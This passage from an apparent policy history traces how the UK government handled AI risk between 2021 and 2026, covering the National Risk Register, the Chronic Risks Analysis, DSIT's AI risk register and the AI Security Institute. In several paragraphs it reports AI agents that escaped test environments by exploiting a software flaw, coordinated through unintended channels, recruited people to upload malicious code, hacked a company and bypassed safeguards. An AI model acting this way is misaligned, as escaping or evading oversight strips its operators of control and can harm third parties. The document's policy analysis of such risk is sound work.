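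The government published its first National AI Strategy on 22 September. In it, ministers said the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the "unforeseeable changes" it would bring to Britain and the world. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) They told the Office for AI, a small government policy unit, to coordinate work across departments to assess long-term AI risks. The same day, Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations.

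Little in earlier British AI policy leads up to that sentence. The campaigners are the obvious candidates for its source, but the record shows at most that they helped make the idea respectable in government at about the right time. They had named the forthcoming AI strategy as a target in June, and Ord had used almost the same phrase, "unaligned artificial general intelligence", in his evidence to the Lords. Yet AI safety researchers in several countries used such phrases, and an official who had read a popular book on the subject could have written the sentence without meeting any of the campaigners. The campaigners welcomed the sentence in their published papers, but those papers do not show who drafted it.

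The Cambridge centre's submission on the resilience strategy can be ruled out as a source because it is dated 27 September. Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021), in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, praised the AI strategy and then attacked the idea that existential risks were too unlikely to plan for. They pointed out that small annual risks accumulate. One set of models put the chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17% a year, which would give a child born in 2021 a nearly 60% chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime. The arithmetic is right if the risk stays constant, although it starts from the high end of a very uncertain range. Their other example was that American and European space agencies prepare for a large asteroid strike, even though the chance of one in the next century may be only one in a million.

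Maas and colleagues wanted central government to measure AI progress and the effects of AI systems already in use. They said contractors and universities could help, but the government should set the objectives and keep the core data. They also asked for outside audits, shared reports of AI incidents, and other ways for companies to prove safety claims, especially about AI used in critical infrastructure.

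Their request on ownership was partly about their own role. If the government was relying on academic centres to notice that an existential risk had become more likely, they wanted to know what to report and what the government would do with a warning. Without an answer, nobody in government was responsible for acting on one.

### What the Lords committee wanted

The Lords committee took evidence from 85 witnesses and published its report in December 2021. Two of its members, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, publicly endorsed *Future Proof* while they sat on the committee. Rees, an astronomer, had co-founded the Cambridge centre, and Browne, a former defence secretary, was a visiting researcher there. Cassidy Nelson and Piers Millett, who had contributed to *Future Proof* on biosecurity, also appeared as witnesses.

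The House of Lords committee's main complaint about the NSRA was its two-year horizon. Hargreaves said that officials could describe risks more precisely over a short period because uncertainty grew over a longer one. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed, telling the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, raised the separate problem of "velocity", or how quickly a risk can go from unlikely to likely. A long horizon does not solve that problem if officials seldom revise their estimates. The peers therefore proposed reassessing risks every year over a five-year horizon, checking fast-changing risks more often, and adding a 15-year assessment for chronic, improbable and especially serious ones.

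They were also unhappy about secrecy. Nine expert groups examined parts of the assessment, but the government did not make their membership readily available. Some of the scientists checking the work on natural hazards lacked the security clearance to read all of it. The peers read the less secret version of the NSRA in June 2021 and concluded that much of it could safely be made public. David Blagden, a lecturer in international security, pointed out that secrecy is much easier to justify for attacks than for accidents, because accidents involve no enemy who could use the information. Loss of control over AI would usually count as an accident.

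Vallance and two of his predecessors, John Beddington and Mark Walport, suggested using more than one scenario for a risk. The committee agreed, and warned that the familiar chart of likelihood against impact could give ministers false confidence when the likelihood was little more than a guess. Its biggest institutional proposal was an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a Government Chief Risk Officer, to set standards and audit departments. The office would have combined the second and third of Ord's lines.

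AI got much less attention. The committee held hearings on AI as a case study, and its members included Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the earlier Lords inquiry into AI. But the published report has case studies on space weather, a volcanic eruption and a damaged reservoir in Derbyshire, and none on AI. None of its 30 recommendations mentions AI, though one covers biological security and another covers emergency plans for reservoirs. The peers accepted much of the campaigners' case for a better risk system but gave no special priority to AI, which Ord considered the greatest risk.

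### Which requests the government adopted

The government replied in March 2022 with the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It agreed with much of the report and rejected only two recommendations outright: a legal duty on infrastructure operators to publish audited continuity plans, and pay for emergency volunteers who missed work. It accepted the need for more ministerial oversight and had already set up a subcommittee of the National Security Council to provide it. When the government agreed to other proposals "in principle", it often meant that it would continue what it was already doing.

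| Request | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Assess risks over more than two years | Extended the period to as much as five years, except for attacks |
| Use several scenarios for a risk | Agreed where this would help, but was still revising the method in 2026 |
| Assess chronic and improbable risks over 15 years | Promised a separate method for chronic risks |
| Publish most of the NSRA | Agreed in principle to share more |
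| Appoint a Chief Risk Officer | Postponed the decision |
| Create an independent body to check preparedness | Postponed the decision |
| Set up an AI Risk Unit in the business department | Gave the Office for AI a coordinating role instead |

The Cabinet Office argued that a Chief Risk Officer might weaken the accountability of the people already responsible for managing each risk. The campaigners believed that accountability was already weak because nobody checked the departments' work. In 2022 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a short paper by Ord, Mercer and the centre's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which repeated the case for the post. The new officer would oversee the ministers who owned risks but would not own any.

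The three authors also asked for an assessment period well beyond two years, better tracking of AI and more technical experts. They no longer mentioned a special AI unit. They hoped that Britain would persuade other countries to copy the three lines of defence, and that this might eventually lead to a United Nations treaty on extreme risks.

The longer assessment period was the campaign's clearest success, but it made little difference for AI. If Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance over a century was correct, and the risk was the same every year, the probability would be about 0.21% over two years and 0.53% over five. Both fall in the second-lowest of the government's five likelihood bands, and the yearly figure is about 100 times the minimum the Cabinet Office had set for most risks in 2019, so on those assumptions the two-year horizon did not exclude AI.

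The campaigners did not expect the risk to be constant, because the AI systems that worried them most did not exist yet. Ord and colleagues cited a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI in 2040. A five-year assessment starting in 2021 would have ended 14 years before that, and even the 15-year version would have ended in 2036. Evidence was a harder problem, because officials wanted data, intelligence or a precedent, and Ord could offer only a careful personal estimate.

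The decision to treat chronic risks separately probably mattered more for AI in the long run. The peers had wanted the NSRA to deal better with slow-moving dangers. The government gave these dangers their own method, which also allowed it to cover AI without writing an emergency scenario for it.

In December 2022 the government published a Resilience Framework, which was more modest than the full strategy Mordaunt had first planned. Ginns and Dannreuther (2022), in *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, welcomed it as a first step. A witness later told a UK Parliament committee that the three lines of defence still did not appear in any overarching framework. At the same hearing Lord Harris, another of *Future Proof*'s endorsers, said the government now had an impressive resilience director. As he understood it, she reported to both a deputy national security adviser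 and the Cabinet Office's head of strategy, which he thought "never inspires confidence".

### How much of this was the campaign's doing

The government's changes to the NSRA had many other supporters. Ministers had announced a review of the method in March 2021, three months before *Future Proof* came out. The government's chief scientific adviser wanted a longer horizon, and the Royal Academy of Engineering carried out a partly independent review. The Cabinet Office stated that it had separately identified many of the improvements that the peers suggested, and that several hundred people had contributed to the work. The dates and the other witnesses support this account, although a government department has an interest in presenting reforms as its own idea. The campaigners were also a small part of the discussion on the resilience strategy, for which the Cabinet Office consulted more than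 1,000 people and organisations.

The requests more particular to the campaigners were less successful. The government postponed the Chief Risk Officer post and never took up the AI unit in the form Ord proposed. Both would have taken money or authority from existing departments, whereas a longer assessment period required very little from them. The campaigners clearly had access to ministers and peers, but this was not enough to overcome that obstacle.

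The campaign probably had a greater effect on what ministers said about AI. A prime minister quoted Ord, a Cabinet Office minister recommended the Oxford institute by name, and a national strategy mentioned unaligned AGI more than a year before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. Few other people in British politics were asking for that in 2021, and these documents give no sign that the intelligence agencies or the National Security Council were.

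This counts against the idea that Britain's security institutions came to frontier AI by themselves. They did give outsiders something to try to influence: a national list of risks, a parliamentary inquiry into it, and senior officials whose job was to think about disasters. It is impossible to tell from the campaign's papers and the government's replies whether ministers would have reached the same position without the campaign. Early drafts of the AI strategy, or the Office for AI's correspondence from the summer of 2021, would be much better evidence.

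## Artificial intelligence in the National Risk Register, 2023 to 2026

AI first appeared in the National Risk Register (NRR) in August 2023, in a passage about risks the register did not cover. That edition was the first that the government based directly on its classified assessment, a change that raised the number of listed risks from 38 to 89. The government left out chronic, or long-term, risks, but the chapter on method briefly described four of them: climate change, antimicrobial resistance, organised crime and AI.

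The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) lists AI among examples of risks "previously found" in the register. This was apparently a mistake, since the trade publication Tech Monitor reported that AI had been added and had never featured before. Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, drew on the same few pages but reported that the government had dropped AI.

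Officials wrote that advances in AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks. Their two examples were an increase in harmful misinformation and, if Britain handled the technology badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. Both are quite different from emergencies such as floods and explosions. The rest of the text mostly described policies that ministers had already announced, including a taskforce on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), a global summit on AI safety, and a central team to monitor AI risks. The register followed British policy on frontier AI, and there is no sign that it helped to start that policy.

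This was partly because officials finished the underlying classified assessment in autumn 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, and the 89 scenarios could hardly reflect the arguments about AI made the following spring.

In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the think tank whose leaders had co-written *Future Proof*, put AI first in a list of ten areas for improvement. CLTR pointed out that AI could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation, and that some of these effects would be acute. It wanted the promised assessment of chronic risks to include extreme ones and to look 15 to 25 years ahead, but it did not ask for a separate entry on loss of control.

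The next edition came out on 16 January 2025, again with 89 risks and no entry for AI. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) lists 11 changes since 2023, from an updated scenario for cyber attacks on the health system to a higher impact score for African swine fever. None of the descriptions mentions AI, which was still classed as a chronic risk. The government had promised a separate process for chronic risks in 2023, and now said it existed. The first results were published on 8 July 2025 as the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

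### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The Cabinet Office wrote the analysis with the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. Using methods from futures research, the team collected literature on each risk and had officials and academics challenge it. They then used workshops and existing government scenarios to consider how each risk might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect each other.

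Each assessment is a few pages of text and a diagram, with no likelihood, impact score or worst-case scenario. The mitigations are only examples, which "may not represent current government policy". The government published 25 of the 26 assessments, including the one on AI. It held back the one on end-to-end encryption, which it was still reviewing.

The AI entry is four pages long. Officials defined AI as machines that perform cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning and problem-solving. They said they were focusing on frontier AI, though many of the risks also applied to other systems. The only measure of technical progress they gave was the computing power used to train AI models, which they said was doubling every three to four months, or growing 8- to 16-fold a year.

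After that opening, a reader might expect the entry to be mainly about the dangers of very capable models. Much of it concerns harms that older and simpler systems can also cause. Grouped by cause (the government did not group them this way), the harms are:

| Cause | Harms in the entry |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use of AI | Biased decisions, privacy and copyright problems, lost jobs and income tax, global inequality, energy use |
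| People misusing AI | Disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse material, bioweapons, more effective organised crime |
| People tampering with AI | Poisoned training data |
| Competition between companies or states | Concentrated market power, an AI arms race |
| AI acting outside human control | None |

The closest reference to loss of control is a remark in the definition that advances in AI may outpace safety measures. Officials expected that, in the short term, AI-generated disinformation would increase mistrust and easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, would help less skilled attackers. In the longer term, they were uncertain about jobs and an arms race.

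The diagram shows the same emphasis. It connects AI to seven other risks, five of them chronic. The two acute risks, a cyber attack and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, are both deliberate, and the diagram does not connect AI to any accident.

Officials almost certainly knew about loss of control when they wrote the entry. *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, an October 2023 paper from the Government Office for Science, discusses it, and the entry cites an annex to that paper. The first mitigation the entry lists is the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, which also researches how to keep AI under control. The government has not explained why the entry leaves out loss of control. Officials from many departments may have found it easier to agree on harms that had already happened, such as fraud and bias, than on one that had not.

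The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, so the current entry may have to last until 2029. If training compute kept doubling at the stated rate for four years, it would grow by a factor of about 4,000 to 65,000 before officials revised the text.

### Seven additions in 2026

The register published on 14 July 2026 has 95 risks. The government removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies to Europe, because Britain now relies less on Russian gas. According to the guide that the UK government published with it, the additions were:

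- interference in British democracy
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- digital resilience failure
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

The press release mentions a cyber attack on police systems, which is probably the criminal justice entry described differently. Seven additions and one removal account for the increase from 89 entries to 95, so no new AI entry has been overlooked.

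AI appears mainly as a reason to expect more and better attacks. Officials explained in the guide that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and reducing the skill attackers need. The Cabinet Office's press release *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) linked the new cyber entries to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. As with Huawei and company takeovers, the focus was on hostile outsiders, and AI entered the register as a tool for adversaries already listed there.

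Digital resilience failure is the risk in the register closest to an AI accident, because it can happen without anyone intending it. Officials based it on the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world. On the 2026 chart it scores 4 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a 5% to 25% chance over five years.

Officials added an entry based on the outage two years after it happened. They also drew on reported cyber attacks on water companies for the new water entry, and on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal for the existing entry on power failure. All these changes followed actual events, but an AI system escaping control had no comparable precedent when officials were preparing the 2026 edition. The first widely reported incidents came that same summer.

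### The AI risk register

The government has a list of AI risks that includes loss of control, but the public cannot read it. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis answered Iqbal Mohamed's question about the next NRR by pointing out that AI was already a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had an AI risk register that covered national security, defence, the economy and society, and included loss-of-control scenarios.

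Most of what is known about this register comes from short ministerial answers. DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023, as the white paper on AI had promised. Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, said in September 2024 that one of the team's main jobs was to maintain the register. When an earlier minister, Saqib Bhatti, was asked for the criteria for adding a risk, he gave no threshold but listed factors the team would consider, such as what models can do, how developers release them, who uses them, and how far existing measures reduce the danger.

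According to Bhatti, the team also finds an owner for each risk somewhere in government. When he was asked whether DSIT had to act on a new risk by a deadline, he said that the right plan depended on the risk and that DSIT was often not the lead department. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep their own logs of AI risks and share them with the team.

The Conservative government had planned to make the register public. When an MP asked in early 2024 how many risks were on it, DSIT gave no number but said that publication would begin that spring, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. Labour won the general election in July. By December, Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser who had criticised the NSRA's two-year horizon, would say only that the new government was considering how best to engage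 the public on AI risks.

It is also unclear what officials mean by loss of control, and a risk owner can hardly write a scenario without knowing which events would count. On the same day as his question about the NRR, Mohamed asked DSIT for its definition and whether other departments shared it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied by describing AISI's research and saying that many experts took the possibility seriously, but he gave no definition. In July 2025, a government-commissioned report by the research organisation RAND had recommended that governments and developers agree on a clear, shared definition.

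Another department may since have taken over the register. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported in July that the new government was disbanding DSIT. A committee letter from September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), addresses Narayan as a minister in both the Cabinet Office and a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. Either department could plausibly be responsible for the register now. If it is the Cabinet Office, it runs both the national list of emergencies and the list that includes loss of control, which would make it easier to move a scenario from one to the other.

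The AI register is good evidence that officials take loss of control seriously enough to write scenarios about it, but it is a poor substitute for an entry in the NRR. Local resilience forums use the classified NSRA, and businesses and charities plan from its public version, the NRR. In their answers, ministers do not mention anyone outside central government using the AI register.

### How officials would score loss of control

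An official writing an NSRA entry on loss of control would first have to decide whether the risk was malicious, because officials assess malicious risks over two years by examining the attacker and target, and non-malicious risks over five years using data and models.

The incidents of summer 2026 show why the choice is awkward. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament about several cases, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) went beyond what their operators intended. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel nobody had meant to give them. Some tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet. According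 to the House of Commons committee's letter, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

If a criminal had done this, officials could have scored it as a cyber attack. But the agents' operators had set them a task without asking for a break-in, so the operators had no hostile intent for officials to assess. It is doubtful whether the agents themselves had intentions in the intelligence analyst's sense. The incident also differed from familiar accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage, in which software stopped working. These agents worked well enough to get around obstacles, including some put there deliberately.

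Officials could adapt the method they use to assess attacks by replacing intent with propensity, meaning how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance. AISI already studies both the capabilities a model would need to evade control and the propensity of models to do so. But test results may not carry over to ordinary use, especially if a model can detect the test. Officials could instead treat loss of control as an accident, but they would then need a record of past events, and so far that record consists of a handful of unusual cases from one summer.

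A short assessment period causes a different problem, because officials have to consider when the danger will arrive as well as how large it is. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years at 10%. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 0.53% a year and 2.6% over five years, which scores 3 on the government's scale. If the whole risk falls in the second decade, because AI systems are not dangerous enough before then, the chance over the first five years is close to zero, which scores 1.

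The table adds a case in which the yearly risk rises steadily from zero. Its last two columns show what officials would find if they repeated the exercise after ten years in which nothing had gone wrong.

| How the 10% is spread over 20 years | Chance in years 1–5 | Score | Chance in years 11–15 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk every year | 2.6% | 3 | 2.6% | 3 |
| Rises steadily from zero | 0.7% | 2 | 3.2% | 3 |
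| Second decade only, same risk every year | About 0% | 1 | 5.1% | 4 |

In the last case, the score would stay at 1 for the first five years. A year later it would be 3, because the five-year window would include the first dangerous year. Frequent updates would reflect this change if officials knew when the dangerous period would begin. Officials would still have at most five years' warning, which may be too little for work like designing safer systems or negotiating a treaty.

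A low likelihood score would not by itself keep AI off the register. Officials put a nuclear accident at a British power station in the lowest likelihood band, but they still include it because the consequences would be so severe. The short period would instead affect how urgent an AI entry looked next to the others.

The open-ended top band of the impact scale can mislead too. For example, a risk with a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people and one with a 0.5% chance of killing 5 million both score 5 for deaths, but the first scores 4 for likelihood and the second only 2. Anyone ranking them by their position on the chart would therefore put the first risk higher, even though the second has 125 times as many expected deaths (25,000 compared with 200).

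This matters less for emergency planning than for setting priorities. Planners use a scenario's casualty numbers as well as its score, so they could tell these two risks apart. In the most extreme AI scenarios, however, there might be no functioning emergency services. A government worried about human extinction would need to focus on prevention, but the NRR is mainly a tool for people who will have to respond.

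### Should loss of control have its own entry?

The government has a reasonable case for treating AI as a chronic risk. Many of the harms people expect from AI would be worse versions of emergencies already on the register, and a general AI entry could count the same cyber attack twice. Emergency planners also care more about effects than causes. A hospital whose computers fail needs to keep treating patients, whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent.

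The likelihood of loss of control is also very uncertain. In a briefing for a debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library reported that experts disagreed about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control would become a significant risk. Narayan later pointed out that all of the summer's incidents had happened in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. In his view, existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

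Chronic risks are supposed to influence the register through the owners of acute risks. Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, told MPs that policy makers were "encouraged" to consider chronic risks at every update. Under the firmer wording of the 2026 guide, risk owners "must also evidence" the effects of chronic risks, including AI. The department responsible for the risk of a cyber attack on water infrastructure, for example, has to consider whether AI lets less skilled attackers attempt one, and could raise the likelihood score if so.

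This probably works well for misuse of AI, because the misuse falls under an existing entry. It works less well for loss of control. The guide refers risk owners to the chronic risks in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, where the AI entry does not name loss of control, so an official could follow the rule carefully and never consider it. If an AI agent caused an emergency unlike any of the 95 risks, none of their owners would have been responsible for considering it in advance.

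The government often lists the same subject as both a chronic and an acute risk, so Jarvis's point that AI was already a chronic risk does not really answer Mohamed's question either. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers animal diseases, plant pests, and changes in terrorism and cyber threats, while the register covers foot and mouth disease, particular outbreaks of plant pests, terrorist attacks and cyber attacks. The chronic entries describe trends, and the acute ones describe events. Officials could list AI in both ways too.

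The Lords Library's account of loss of control, which draws on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, suggests a way to divide the risk. In passive loss of control, people gradually stop supervising AI because its decisions are too fast or complex to follow, or because they trust it too much. This closely fits the government's definition of a chronic risk. Active loss of control, in which a system works to undermine or evade human control, could happen within days and need an emergency response.

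The government has moved some way towards this view since the July edition. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, officials named loss of control as a risk from which essential services such as hospitals and utilities needed better protection. They warned that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are set up to handle. Such a risk calls for faster emergency responses, so it is hard to describe as purely chronic. Officials also planned to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, which would provide some of the data needed to score the risk.

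Parliament has also become more concerned. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AI agents had broken out of test environments, bypassed safeguards and accessed government systems. It concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. These findings weaken the objection that a register entry would have no precedent, although none of the incidents was close to a national emergency.

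The best remaining objection comes from the Cabinet Office's own test for new entries, which is whether a scenario has consequences that no existing entry covers. An AI agent that shut down a water company's systems would do much the same damage as a criminal who did so, but the response might differ. Officials could not deter or prosecute an AI agent, and might have to persuade its developer, quite possibly a foreign company, to shut it down. An agent could also affect several sectors at once, whereas the existing cyber entries mostly concern one sector each. Those differences seem large enough to justify an entry on a serious incident involving autonomous agents, though they would not justify one on human extinction, which emergency planners could do very little about.

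Difficulty with scoring need not prevent this, since the public register already contains risks without scores. In 2023 the government described attacks on a NATO member and on the British mainland without placing either on the chart. In 2025 it removed the score from its entry for a malicious drone incident but kept the entry.

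## From the Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

Much of what the British government knows first-hand about loss of control comes from one team, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The team has had four names since 2023. It began as a project to help Britain build and use AI, and within five months it was testing whether the most capable models were dangerous.

### A taskforce for growth

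Ministers first announced the taskforce in March 2023 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update to Britain's strategy for defence, security and foreign policy. On 24 April, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan gave it an initial £100 million and called it the Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for foundation-model infrastructure and buying AI for public services, with the first pilots expected within six months. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the Vaccines Taskforce, the expert team that had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines.

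Ministers were thinking mainly about growth. They cited research suggesting that broad use of foundation models could triple national productivity growth, and they wanted Britain to have "sovereign" capabilities. They also promised to prioritise safety and reliability, largely so that businesses and the public would trust AI enough to adopt it.

The wish for sovereign capability has more to do with Britain's older worry about relying on foreign suppliers, as in the Huawei case, than with a security habit. Its announcement in a national-security strategy is therefore weaker evidence of such a habit than it seems. In April the two ministers did not mention models escaping human control.

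The emphasis changed over the next few weeks. In May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, and within a week all three had signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June he announced that Britain would host an AI safety summit and that the three companies would give the government access to their models for safety research.

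He also chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. That April, Hogarth had written an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". In the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Sunak still mentioned the economy and public services first, then said Britain owed it to future generations to ensure AI developed safely.

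On 7 September 2023 the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, Hogarth described the mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate the risks of the most capable models. For example, a model that was good at writing software might help attackers break into computers, and one that was good at biology might help someone make a weapon. Hogarth wanted a neutral third party to do the testing, because otherwise the companies would be assessing their own models.

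People outside government noticed the change. At a hearing, the chair of a Lords committee asked witnesses about the government's "pivot" since its white paper on AI regulation, published only that March.

### Who staffed and advised it

When Hogarth arrived in June, the technology department, DSIT, had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth's researchers had more than 50 years of frontier AI experience between them. By the time of the second progress report, Hogarth, in *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the figure at 150 years. (It is an odd measure, since one veteran counts for as much as several recent graduates, but the growth was real.)

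The recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director. David Krueger, who worked on AI alignment at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, was a civil servant who had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, in the first year of the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team.

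Press reports that GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser had seats on the advisory board were correct. Hogarth's first report lists Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security. A third security official, Alex van Someren, was the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The other four initial members were:

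- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who was helping to prepare the summit for Sunak

Security officials were therefore the largest group on the board. Keast-Butler and Collins were still members in late 2024, when the AI Security Institute reviewed its first year.

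The security officials on the taskforce's board had less authority than their titles might suggest, because the board only gave advice. Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and DSIT controlled the money. By contrast, the head of the NCSC had chaired the board that oversaw Huawei's evaluation centre. If security officials had designed the taskforce, they would probably have given themselves a similar role.

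The early research on loss of control came mostly from non-profit groups. ARC Evals, the taskforce's first partner in this area, had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. The taskforce also worked with RAND and the cyber security firm Trail of Bits. By the second report it had 11 partners, whose subjects included deceptive behaviour by models, biosecurity and cyber security.

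The earlier campaign on extreme risks also had a direct link to AISI. Jade Leung, who had contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, became the institute's chief technology officer. By December 2025 she was also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. *Future Proof* had recommended that the government bring in AI experts, and two years later Hogarth was recruiting them with far more money than the report had requested. People from the campaign's network, who had been asking the government to deal with extreme risks, thus later held senior jobs doing so, though this doesn't prove that the campaign caused the taskforce.

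### The Bletchley Park summit

Sunak held the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where GCHQ's predecessor broke German codes during the Second World War. The week before, the government published a discussion paper on frontier AI with two supporting papers.

*Future Risks of Frontier AI*, a supporting paper by the Government Office for Science, describes five scenarios for the world in 2030. In one, capable but unpredictable AI systems are in wide use. In another, many different groups misuse AI, and in a third the technology proves disappointing. The paper does not estimate the likelihood of any scenario, so an official could not have transferred one directly to the National Risk Register.

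The House of Lords Library cites the paper's argument that loss of control could pose an existential threat if an AI system was given, or gained, control over something like weapons or financial systems. The paper says the evidence was too weak to rule this out, but notes that many experts considered it very unlikely.

The other supporting paper, on generative AI up to 2025, was closer to a conventional security assessment. It predicted that the technology would amplify existing threats, such as cyber attacks and fraud, more than it would create new ones. Sunak said the government's published analysis included an assessment by the intelligence agencies. The security officials' known contribution therefore fits the debate about misuse better than the one about control, on which the Government Office for Science wrote much more.

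The summit's main product was the Bletchley Declaration, which twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed along with the EU. The signatories warned of substantial risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that people might deliberately use a model to do harm, or a model might do something its makers never wanted. They were especially worried about cyber security, biotechnology and disinformation, and mentioned fairness, bias and privacy more briefly. They agreed that it was urgent to understand these risks better, but accepted no binding rules.

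Britain signed a declaration warning about unintended loss of control 20 months before its officials left the subject out of the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The declaration was a diplomatic document and did not require anyone to own the risk or plan for it.

At the summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. According to techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, its three jobs were testing advanced models, doing basic research on AI safety, and sharing information. The testing plans in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* included loss of control, but also biased outputs and discrimination.

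### Who made the choices in 2023

Sunak and his staff made most of the political choices, including to hold the summit, to have the taskforce report directly to the prime minister, and to appoint a chair who was publicly worried about advanced AI. Researchers supplied most of the technical programme, especially the work on autonomy and deception. The AI companies decided how much access to give to their models, so they had some control over what anyone else could test. Security officials gave advice, contributed to the published analysis, and presumably helped with secret matters such as biological weapons, about which outside researchers would know less.

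This division is approximate, because the board's advice was private and the director of GCHQ might have had a lot of influence behind the scenes. But even without such influence, the public record explains the change of direction between April and September fairly completely. The prime minister met company leaders who said their technology might be extremely dangerous, and then hired people who had been studying that danger for years.

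The institute relied on companies for access to their models and had no legal power to demand it. At the summit, leading developers had agreed that governments could test their models before release. The following year, a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to get this access to some models, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. Huawei's testers had also had to wait for the company's code, but the government could threaten to keep Huawei out of British networks. A British ban on an American AI model would have been much harder to imagine in 2024.

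### The renaming of February 2025

Labour won the general election in July 2024. On 14 February 2025, the new technology secretary announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. He confirmed this in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025).

Three days before the announcement, Britain had declined to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, which the House of Lords Library describes as mainly about inclusivity and sustainability. The US government had also refused to sign, and Vice-President JD Vance had told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Kyle did not cite American politics as a reason for the new name, but it probably made "security" an easier word to use with Washington than "safety".

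*AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament, set out the changes. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and with the Laboratory for AI Security Research. It would also draw on the NCSC's expertise. Kyle wanted the institute to test models "wherever they come from", whether or not the developer had made them freely available.

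He said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". In his view, the new name simply described the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

That was mostly true. The director of GCHQ had advised the team since 2023, and it had studied cyber attacks and biological weapons from the beginning. But Kyle's account oversimplified its work on bias. The Frontier AI Taskforce had brought in two researchers from the Collective Intelligence Project to design "social evaluations" of frontier models, and in early 2024 the institute published an experiment on whether language models gave different career advice to people from different social backgrounds. Such research was a small part of the institute's work, and ministers had now made clear that they no longer wanted it.

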